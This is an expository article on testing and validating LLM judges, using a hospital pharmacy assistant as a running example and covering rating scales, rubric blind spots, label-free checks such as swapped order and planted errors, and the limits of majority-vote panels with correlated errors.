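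These findings are compatible if judges depart from a reference mainly when it contradicts something they learned in training. Training doesn't cover a booking date or an unpublished dilution rule, so a judge will probably miss an error in a reference about either. The hospital therefore most needs accurate references on topics that the judge's training covered least. It should also ask the pharmacist for some local rules that differ from common practice, and check that the judge passes answers that follow them.

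### Scores and scales

Developers often ask a judge for a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Without a reference answer, most fluent answers get high marks. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate both responses in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. On the ten-point scale, some strong judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8.

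Compressed scores produce many ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two responses in 42.5%. On the ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, but the share of pairs scored in the wrong order rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. Scores also changed between runs when the model's output was allowed to vary. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

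One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it gives a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9, the score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4. The same prompt then gives the same score every time, and ties become rare. A similar method asks the model if a response is good and uses the probability that it answers "yes". In comparisons of two responses, both methods matched or improved on ordinary ratings, by up to five percentage points on average. But both require access to the model's probabilities, and a finer score can still be too generous.

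Very fine scales don't seem to bring judges closer to people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models and 12 graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and agreement between the two groups was highest on the 0 to 5 scale. For the hospital's pass rate, two levels are enough if the prompt defines an acceptable answer. The pharmacist can then use the same two labels, which makes it easy to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Probability-weighted scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the assistant, where small differences matter.

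### Errors that rubrics miss

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with several narrow ones, which makes grading easier to inspect, but it may miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) put one known medical error into each of many otherwise unchanged answers, then scored the original and altered versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. On each benchmark, the most common result was a tie. The AUC for telling the two versions apart was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question rather than HealthBench's eleven.

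HealthBench's rubrics gave a higher score to the original answer than to the version with an error in most pairs for only three of 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least, although clinicians largely agreed that such errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score unchanged. Ties were also the most common result when two other models regraded part of the data, so a better grader would probably not solve the problem.

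The criteria are the main cause. A criterion such as "Gives the correct dose" doesn't state the dose, so the judge has to work it out, as in reference-free judging. A criterion about the dose also doesn't cover a dangerous extra sentence about another drug. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues took a set of detailed rubrics and removed the criteria that checked specific facts. For the errors hardest to detect, the AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs.

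Adding criteria for known types of error helped in some cases. With a criterion about invented evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of planted fabrications, but it also flagged many real studies, especially recent ones. Farrow and colleagues also tried splitting answers into separate claims and searching for evidence on each. Among 380 pairs that the rubric had left tied, this method found about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been justified.

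Even when a criterion covers the right fact, a judge may credit answers that lack it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a judge that accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from the answers but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines could remove a good part of the errors.

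The pharmacy's rubric should therefore contain the actual values, as in "gives an infusion time of at least 100 minutes". It also needs one criterion for everything else, such as "every dose, rate and warning in the answer agrees with the protocol". The judge can apply that criterion only if the protocol is in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues found that a source and stated requirements work well together, since the source accounted for the whole increase in errors the judge caught and the requirements did most to reduce false alarms.

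### Choosing a set-up

The hospital doesn't have to use one set-up for every question. For each part of an answer, it can use the first of these that applies:

1. **An exact rule:** use software. This suits maximum rates, unit conversions and dose arithmetic, as long as the software can reliably extract the numbers. Judges can be poor at such checks. When Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in arithmetic solutions, only about a fifth of its complaints were justified, even with the problem in view.
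2. **A protocol that covers the question:** show the judge the current passage, chosen independently of the assistant's retriever, and require a citation for each complaint. Add a rubric with specific values if an answer must include certain points.
3. **No usable source, but one correct answer that an expert has checked:** show the judge that reference. If several answers are acceptable, have the expert turn the reference into criteria instead.
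4. **None of these:** use a reference-free judge only for public knowledge on which it has shown high competence, or for qualities such as clarity. Send questions about local practice to the pharmacist, or report them as ungraded.

The second rule applies to most of the 2,000 generated questions, because each one came from a protocol passage. The hospital can leave their model-written reference answers out of the judge's prompt, because those answers came from the same passages and add no independent evidence.

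## Testing a judge before any expert has labelled anything

The hospital's judge now grades each answer against the protocol passage that applies to it. Before the pharmacist spends any of the ten hours checking its verdicts, the hospital can run several tests that need some computing time but no labels. A judge that fails any of them needs repair or replacement before the pharmacist reviews its work, though a judge that passes them all can still be wrong. The table lists the tests roughly from least to most computing time.

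| Test | Extra work | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, constant or truncated outputs | Reading the score file | Lost verdicts, or a judge that gives everything the same mark | Whether any verdict is right |
| Repeated runs | One more verdict per answer and run | Verdicts that depend on chance | Errors that recur every time |
| Swapped answer order | A second verdict per pair | Verdicts that depend on position | All other biases |
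| Harmless rewording | Rewriting answers and checking that the meaning is unchanged | Verdicts that depend on wording | Whether a change of meaning would change the verdict |
| Preference cycles | 30 verdicts per question with six answers | Criteria that shift between comparisons | A consistent but wrong preference |
| Control answers | Assembling a few dozen answers | A judge that cannot tell good answers from useless ones | Everything between these extremes |
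| Planted errors | Making the errors and checking that they are errors | Blindness to known mistakes | How often the judge misses the assistant's own mistakes |

### Reading the score file

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, audited the raw scores of five judges for an AI coach that gives dental hygiene students feedback. Each judge had to give 8,400 scores, rating 1,200 responses on seven criteria. Gemma-4-31B-it left out only 137 scores (1.6%), but the gaps affected 125 responses, about one in ten. They were more common with longer prompts, and running the judge again on the missing items produced the same gaps. If the hospital's judge failed in this way on long protocols, the pass rate would leave out what may be the most complicated questions.

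Constant scores are harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response in four of the six sets full marks for following instructions. The responses may all have followed their instructions, or the judge may have failed to detect violations. The hospital could test this by having the judge score a few answers that plainly break an instruction.

Broken outputs from the system under test can be used to check the judge without expert labels, because anyone can see that they are defective. In the dental study, 35 responses reached the length limit, nearly all after continuing past the feedback into repeated, unrelated or invented text. DeShong and colleagues compared them with 365 complete responses from the same two versions of the coach. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the complete responses an average of 0.955 for following instructions and the truncated ones 0.271. For relevance,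 Granite-4.2-30B gave the complete responses 0.992 and the truncated ones 0.979. A judge that barely lowers its relevance scores for such defective responses is probably not taking their endings into account.

### Repeated runs and swapped order

Grading a few hundred answers twice shows how many verdicts depend on chance, but it cannot reveal an error that recurs every time. Norman and colleagues found a clear example of such an error in their study of 21 judges, which covered 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments.

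Part of that study compared the judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, the general chat benchmark from 2023, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement with people, probably in large part because the raw figure leaves out ties. On RewardBench, whose pairs each have one preferred answer, the average gap was 10.2 points. The gap therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and a published agreement rate is a poor substitute for testing the judge on the hospital's own answers.

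The other tests in the study needed no labels. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. They ran both this test and the repeatability test on sixteen judges. These included the two repeatable but biased judges mentioned earlier, Qwen 3 8B (repeatability 0.992, position bias 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (repeatability 0.988, position bias 0.125).

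High repeatability and strong bias are compatible because a repeated run gives the judge exactly the same input. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. On 62 pairs it prefers the same answer either way, and on the other 38 it chooses whichever answer comes first. If its output involves no randomness, a second run returns identical verdicts and repeatability is perfect. Yet the first position wins half the comparisons of the 62 pairs and all the comparisons of the 38:

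0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 1 = 0.69

That is a position bias of 0.19, about the same as Qwen 3 8B's. Swapping the answers would reveal all 38 pairs, none of which would show up in any number of repeated runs.

Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench but 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder set. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

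This test matters to the hospital when it compares two versions of the assistant. The hospital can have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdicts conflict. The test doesn't apply to a judge that grades one answer at a time, because there is no order to swap.

### Harmless rewording

For single answers, the nearest equivalent is to change the wording but not the meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. When an edit changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. Reordering clauses changed verdicts most often, in 8.4% of cases.

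Harmless edits are hard to make. Chen and colleagues had a model write 190 of them, but only 96 were usable after three people had checked them. In an early batch, the model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that the evidence may not support. The annotators also disagreed about whether naming something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. A model that shortens the pharmacy's "at least 100 minutes" to "100 minutes" has changed the rule. The hospital should use software to check that the rewording keeps all numbers, units and qualifying words, and then have somebody read a sample.

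A judge with stable verdicts may still miss changes in meaning. For example, a judge that passes everything would keep its verdict after every rewording, so the hospital should report the result for rewordings together with the result for edits that do change the meaning.

### Cycles among preferences

Suppose the hospital compares three versions of the assistant, and the judge prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No ranking fits these preferences, so at least one must be wrong. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used such contradictions to test 13 judges on 650 questions without any labels. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs and, in both orders, 30 verdicts. They calculated two measures:

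- **Instability:** the share of the 15 pairs for which swapping the order does not simply reverse the verdict.
- **Order violation:** the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was unstable on 7.2% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25.0% when all six came from a single model. The hospital's situation is closer to the second case because it will mostly compare small variants of one assistant.

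The search for cycles adds little to the swap test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unstable on 25.0% of the 15 pairs per question. Each unstable pair needs at least one changed verdict, so the order violation had to be at least 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. It was 4.08, which means only about 0.3 verdicts per question needed changing for any reason other than the swapped order. The results for most of the other judges are similar. The hospital can easily afford a full run, which needs 19,500 verdicts and costs less than seven dollars with a cheap model, but the swap test alone would reveal most of the inconsistency.

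Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to criteria that shift from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote a rubric once per question and used it for every pair, instability fell by 16.1% and order violation by 11.0%.

Both measures had rank correlations of nearly 0.9 with the judges' error rates on human-labelled questions. They are useful for choosing between judges that differ greatly in quality, although part of the correlation may reflect that stronger models are better at everything. They cannot establish that a particular judge is accurate, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would produce no cycles and would give the same verdict when the answers were swapped.

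Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate-level participants compare answers. The participants' instability on the harder set was 33.2%, worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure reflects only inconsistency in its own judgments.

### Control answers

Control answers are answers whose correct grade is obvious from how they were made. The hospital can take 30 of its generated questions and give the judge three answers to each:

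1. A known good answer, such as the protocol's own sentence on the infusion time. The judge should pass it.
2. A good answer to another question. The judge should fail it.
3. A restatement of the question, such as "You need to infuse 1 g of the antibiotic over the correct time." The judge should fail it.

Pairing a question with the answer to a different question is a particularly useful control for a source-grounded judge. If the prompt asks only whether the answer agrees with the protocol, the judge may pass a true statement that does not help the nurse. The control is harder if both questions concern the same drug, for instance if a question about a child is answered with an adult's infusion rate.

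Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, used all three controls in a benchmark of 81 German public-law exam cases. Three judges compared each essay with a reference solution, and the median of their marks was the essay's score. The reference solutions scored 100, while solutions to the wrong case and repetitions of the facts scored 0. Essays by 32 models scored between 4.81 and 76.42 on average. The judges could see the reference solution, so recognising it was easy. The controls confirm that the judges use the ends of the scale correctly, but they give no reason to trust the difference between scores of 55 and 60.

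### Two ways to plant an error

Planted errors test whether a judge notices a mistake in an answer that otherwise looks good. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduced FBI, an early large test of this kind for model judges, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They credit CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language models, for the approach. They produced 2,400 altered answers to 500 prompts. Of these, 1,884 contained an error from one of 22 categories and 516 were harmless variants.

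The judges missed more than half of the errors on average. With a simple prompt, GPT-4-Turbo left its score unchanged for 54% of the factual errors and 25% of the reasoning errors. Adding a rubric raised these rates to 73% and 33%. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but did not lower the score, so the hospital should read some explanations as well as count verdicts.

Llama-3-70B marked down nearly everything when it could see a reference answer. It gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of the harmless variants. Without the harmless variants, the 1% figure would have made it look like an excellent judge.

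FBI plants errors by editing the answer. Software can change "100 minutes" to "10 minutes" in hundreds of answers with little effort, and the location of every error is known. But an edit can leave clues in the rest of the answer. If the answer still warns against infusing too quickly, the judge may detect the contradiction without consulting the protocol.

The second method is to alter the source passages. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, chose one fact behind the answer to each question and rewrote every passage that stated or implied it. In one example, they changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models then answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three models judged the answers against the original passages. An answer that repeated the 35% figure was wrong, but it read naturally because nothing in the altered passages contradicted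 it.

This takes more work. Each record needed changes to three passages on average, and some needed as many as 14. Of the 300 records, 25 failed at least one validation check. Only about half of the answers adopted the false claim outright. Others refused, mentioned both values or avoided the point.

In a simpler variant, the hospital keeps the answer the same and changes only the judge's passage. If the altered passage says "at least 120 minutes", the answer "100 minutes", which was correct before, becomes wrong. This tests whether the judge follows the passage it receives or relies on what it learned in training. The altered protocols must never reach the assistant that ward staff use.

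### What the detection rates mean

Two further studies from 2026 planted errors by editing text. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues inserted 472 faults into the work of AI research agents, including their reasoning, tool use and final reports. Fourteen judges scored the original and altered versions separately. Chen and colleagues made small edits that each made a scientific claim go beyond its evidence, and kept the 246 edits that at least two of three annotators confirmed had this effect.

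| Study | Planted error | What counted as detection | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time to REFLECT* | One fault in a long record or report | A lower score than the original | Best judge: 45.7% (reasoning), 54.5% (tool use), 47.5% (reports) |
| Chen and colleagues | A claim that exceeds its evidence | A changed verdict | Average 31.9%, best judge 56.1% |
| Selvam and Ghosh | An answer that follows an altered passage | A reported error | 84.6% of verdicts |

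The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the judges. In *Time to REFLECT*, a judge that gave both versions the same score was counted as missing the fault, even if it had noticed it. The faults were also easy to overlook in long texts, and GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it scored only the affected part of a report. Chen and colleagues used mostly small or inexpensive judges, so stronger ones might do better on their edits. Selvam and Ghosh's judges had the narrower task of looking for contradictions with passages they were shown. This task is the closest to the hospital's set-up, and the judges still missed about 15% of the errors.

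Detection also depends on the kind of error. Chen and colleagues found that their judges detected 38.3% of edits that made a claim cover more cases, but only 26.2% of edits that made it more certain. Removing a cautious word such as "may" was the hardest change to detect, at 21.0%, while the judges caught 37.9% of removed conditions. The pharmacy's protocols contain many conditions, and an answer that omits "if kidney function is normal" can be as dangerous as one with a wrong number, so the hospital should plant both kinds of error.

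Suppose the hospital copies 50 answers from the protocols and changes the dose in each, and the judge flags 32 of them as wrong. The detection rate is 32 ÷ 50 = 64%, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 76%. The hospital should also give the judge the 50 unaltered answers. If the judge flags 10 of those, it may have flagged some of the 32 altered answers for reasons other than the dose. The safest rule is to count a detection only if the judge's explanation identifies the wrong dose.

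Apparent false alarms also need careful checking. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 cases in which a judge reported an error even though the answer had avoided the planted claim. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, genuine error, and none of the 25 was a clear false alarm.

The 64% is not the judge's specificity, because the assistant's own bad answers will contain other kinds of mistake in other proportions. Suppose 30% of them have a wrong dose, 40% omit a condition and 30% apply an adult rule to a child, and that the judge catches 64%, 35% and 50% of these. Its specificity would be

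0.30 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.48

Even for wrong doses, the judge may catch real mistakes at a different rate from planted ones. Real mistakes are often plausible, and the judge may be prone to the same ones, whereas an arbitrary edit may produce a dose that nobody would give. But a bad real answer may contain several mistakes, which gives the judge more chances to fail it. The rate measured on edited answers could therefore be too high or too low, and only labels on the assistant's real answers can show which.

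The test is therefore better at rejecting a judge than at approving one. A wrong dose in an otherwise copied answer should be among the easiest errors to find when the judge can see the protocol. If the judge misses a third of them, the hospital has good reason to improve the prompt, try another model or leave dose checks to software before using any of the pharmacist's time.

### A screening procedure for a dental hygiene coach

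DeShong and colleagues combined several label-free checks into a six-stage procedure for choosing a judge and a model to send to experts. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on three different amounts of data, up to 3,800 coaching scenarios. After training on each amount, each model responded to 200 other scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the scenarios and the reference feedback. Three of the five judges ran on local hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic hosted the other two.

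1. **Define the criteria.** The team kept only criteria that a rubric could define, such as correctness, relevance and safety, and its rule assigns checks with a known right answer to ordinary software.
2. **Audit the scores.** This stage produced the findings on missing, constant and truncated outputs described above. The team corrected or flagged the affected scores and excluded no judge.
3. **Compare the local judges with the hosted ones.** Two local judges ranked responses about as similarly to the hosted judges as these did to each other on six of seven criteria. Granite-4.2-30B managed this on one and dropped out. Agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy, and the team treated the hosted judges as a point of comparison only.
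4. **Look for favouritism.** The team checked whether judges favoured models from their own family, or models trained on text from their own family. No judge met the criterion for bias, but the intervals were wide enough to hide a small one.
5. **Test whether the choice of model depends on the judge or on the handling of the data.** A difference counted only if both remaining local judges and at least one hosted judge found it, with none finding the opposite. The two fully trained models did not differ on any criterion by this rule.
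6. **Compare the judges with experts.** The team has not yet done this.

The truncated outputs affected the fifth stage. All 35 came from Qwen3-8B, 24 from the version trained on 2,000 scenarios. At that training size, Granite-4.1-8B counted as better on relevance and on following instructions, but neither difference remained after the team removed the truncated responses. In the average scores, a fault in how Qwen3-8B ended its responses had looked like a general difference in quality. The fault is still real, and the team chose Granite-4.1-8B for expert review partly because it never reached the output limit.

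Without the sixth and final stage, DeShong and colleagues cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol was right when it reported invented claims in 39 responses where none of the other four judges did. Claude wrote the reference feedback and no expert had checked it, so a high mark for correctness may only mean that a response resembled Claude's. For the final stage, they propose that experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would qualify if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

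## Using several judges and interpreting their agreement

A judge that passes every label-free test can still be wrong, so many developers add more judges, usually from different companies, and take a majority vote. If the hospital had three judges grade all 2,000 answers, it would pay about three times as much as for one judge and learn how often they agree. Agreement supports a grade more strongly when the judges make their mistakes independently, but the evidence suggests that they mostly do not.

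### Condorcet's argument for a majority

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises for a choice between two options. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and whether one voter is right must be statistically independent of whether the others are. Among groups with an odd number of voters, the majority is then more likely to be right in larger groups, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

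Suppose three judges each grade 80% of the pharmacy answers correctly. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 98% of the time. But if the judges all make mistakes on the same answers, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, however many judges there are.

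According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who don't influence one another still make correlated errors if they rely on the same evidence or have learned the same concepts and methods. The hospital's judges would read the same protocol passage and would have learned pharmacology from much the same public texts. If the passage were out of date, they would probably all be wrong.

### The effective number of judges

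In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a real panel falls short of independence. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

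For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average on MNLI was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k. For n independent judges it would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives

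n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. At the same correlation, three judges are equivalent to 1.68 independent judges and five to 1.95. Adding more judges cannot raise the equivalent number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

Changing the prompt or the randomness setting hardly affected the effective number of judges, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies also made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Ambiguous items explain some of the shared errors, but the effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

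Models also share errors when they answer questions instead of judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 such questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few of these questions were unfair, for example because they depended on a document the models did not have. Shared errors matter when judges have to work out the answer themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the assistant will mark it correct.

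Judges with different designs may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared recent LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On the 84 ratings where Jev was most confidently wrong, three LLM judges gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Still, the hospital should not assume that a judge's errors will be independent because its design is different.

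### Better than the average judge, but not the best

On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges' errors were independent. The average judge was right on 67.5% and the best on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The Colombian law results were similar, with the average model scoring 74.6%, the majority 84.3% and the best model 90.5%.

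Earlier research that favoured panels is compatible with this because, as Kohli notes, it compared panels with the average judge. A majority vote cancels mistakes that only one or two judges make, which helps if the alternative is a judge picked at random. But it overrules the best judge whenever the others share an error. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models tested by Manrique and colleagues was right, but a vote cannot identify which one.

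Before the pharmacist has labelled anything, the hospital doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad one. Once the hospital has identified a good judge from the labels, that judge alone may be just as accurate as the panel and cost a third as much.

Unanimous verdicts are more reliable than disputed ones, but less reliable than you would expect from the number of judges. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the 681 disputed items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never all give the same wrong answer, but these judges did so on 29 items.

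### Estimating the judges' quality from their disagreements

A majority vote counts every judge equally. It seems better to give more weight to good judges, and statisticians have methods for identifying them without knowing any correct answers.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are equally accurate on good and bad answers. Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If b = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge, this simplifies to

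2A₁₂ − 1 = b₁b₂

Say the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32 and b₂b₃ = 0.24, so

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

If the judges are better than chance, b₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time.

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, extends this idea to judges whose sensitivity and specificity differ. A common version works as follows:

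1. Treat the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally correct.
2. Calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity against these provisional verdicts.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is acceptable, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do something similar for judges that compare two answers. Each system i has an unknown quality sᵢ, and each judge k has an unknown discrimination γₖ. The judge prefers system i to system j with probability

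1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Software finds the values that best fit all the comparisons. In one mixed panel, the estimated discrimination was 3.511 for the strongest judge and 0.046 for the weakest. If two systems differed in quality by 1, the strongest judge would prefer the better one 97% of the time and the weakest 51%, so the weakest judge's choices have almost no effect on the results.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, the weighted ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.996, compared with 0.970 for an unweighted ranking. In simulations where judges differed in quality, more comparisons narrowed the unweighted method's confidence intervals but made them miss the true value more often.

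Xu and colleagues warn that discrimination measures how sharply a judge follows the fitted ranking, not whether that ranking is correct. If most of the judges preferred longer answers, the method could give the most weight to the judge that did so most consistently.

### When a shared truth and a shared error look the same

Both methods assume that, once the true quality of the answers is taken into account, the judges' errors are independent. Without some such assumption, agreement cannot separate a shared truth from a shared error. Suppose judges A, B and C grade 100 pharmacy answers:

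| Verdicts of A, B and C | Answers | If A and B are always right | If C is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass, pass | 70 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Pass, pass, fail | 20 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Fail, fail, fail | 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| True pass rate | | 90% | 70% |

C may be too strict, or the 20 answers may apply an adult rule to children and only C detects the error. The verdicts are the same in both cases. A majority vote gives a pass rate of 90%. Dawid–Skene gives the same rate because it assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which would make A and B unlikely to make the same 20 mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) instead considers every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, so it does not rule out either explanation.

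More data of the same kind doesn't help because the judges' verdicts supply too few independent numbers to estimate shared errors. Three judges can produce eight patterns of pass and fail, whose shares add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers. Dawid–Skene uses all seven to estimate its seven unknowns, which are three sensitivities, three specificities and the true pass rate. In general, k judges supply 2ᵏ − 1 numbers, while a model that allows any pattern of shared errors has 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns. Adding judges therefore never supplies enough numbers without further assumptions.

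Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that tests based on the same biological principle are not independent, and that adding terms for this dependence can leave too little information for a unique estimate. However, the simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

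For panels of LLM judges, Dawid–Skene seems to offer little benefit over a simple majority vote. In Kohli's experiments, it was right slightly less often than the majority on MNLI, at 70.7% of items, and did 0.8 points better than the majority on AlphaNLI.

The effective number of judges has the same limitation, because it depends on correlations between the judges' errors, and the hospital needs labels to identify errors. In Kohli's data, the estimate settled after about 200 labelled items, twice as many as the pharmacist can provide.

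### What a ranking can reveal without labels

Ranking two versions of the assistant requires weaker assumptions than estimating a pass rate. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when judges' scores alone would determine the true order of several systems, given unlimited data. For pass-or-fail verdicts, one judge is enough if it is better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system, as in the earlier ranking example.

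With three or more grades, this can fail. Suppose a judge grades answers as 1 (unsafe), 2 (incomplete) or 3 (good), and gives two versions of the assistant these grades:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average if the judge is perfect | Average if it gives half of the unsafe answers a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| New version | 10% | 45% | 45% | 2.35 | 2.25 |

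The last column follows from doubling the share of unsafe answers. For the old version, that share becomes 40%, leaving no incomplete answers and 60% good ones. The true average is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.20. The order of the two versions reverses between the two assumptions, even though the judge treats both versions alike in each case. Vossler and colleagues prove that the distributions of grades can fail to determine which version is better, no matter how many judges there are. This is another reason for the hospital to ask for two grades.

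Rankings are more reliable when systems are far apart in performance. Vossler and colleagues re-estimated the rankings on five benchmarks while allowing the judges' error rates to vary increasingly between systems. The correlation between the new and original rankings stayed above 0.95 on three benchmarks but fell to 0.86 and 0.77 on the other two. On MMLU Pro, a set of exam questions, 95% intervals for each system's rank that reflected only sampling error contained the true rank for 47% of the systems. Intervals that also reflected uncertainty about the judges contained it for all of them, but were wider.

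### Judges that agree too readily

Adding lenient judges to a lenient panel does little to make it stricter. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge all the feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 92.5% of it valid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

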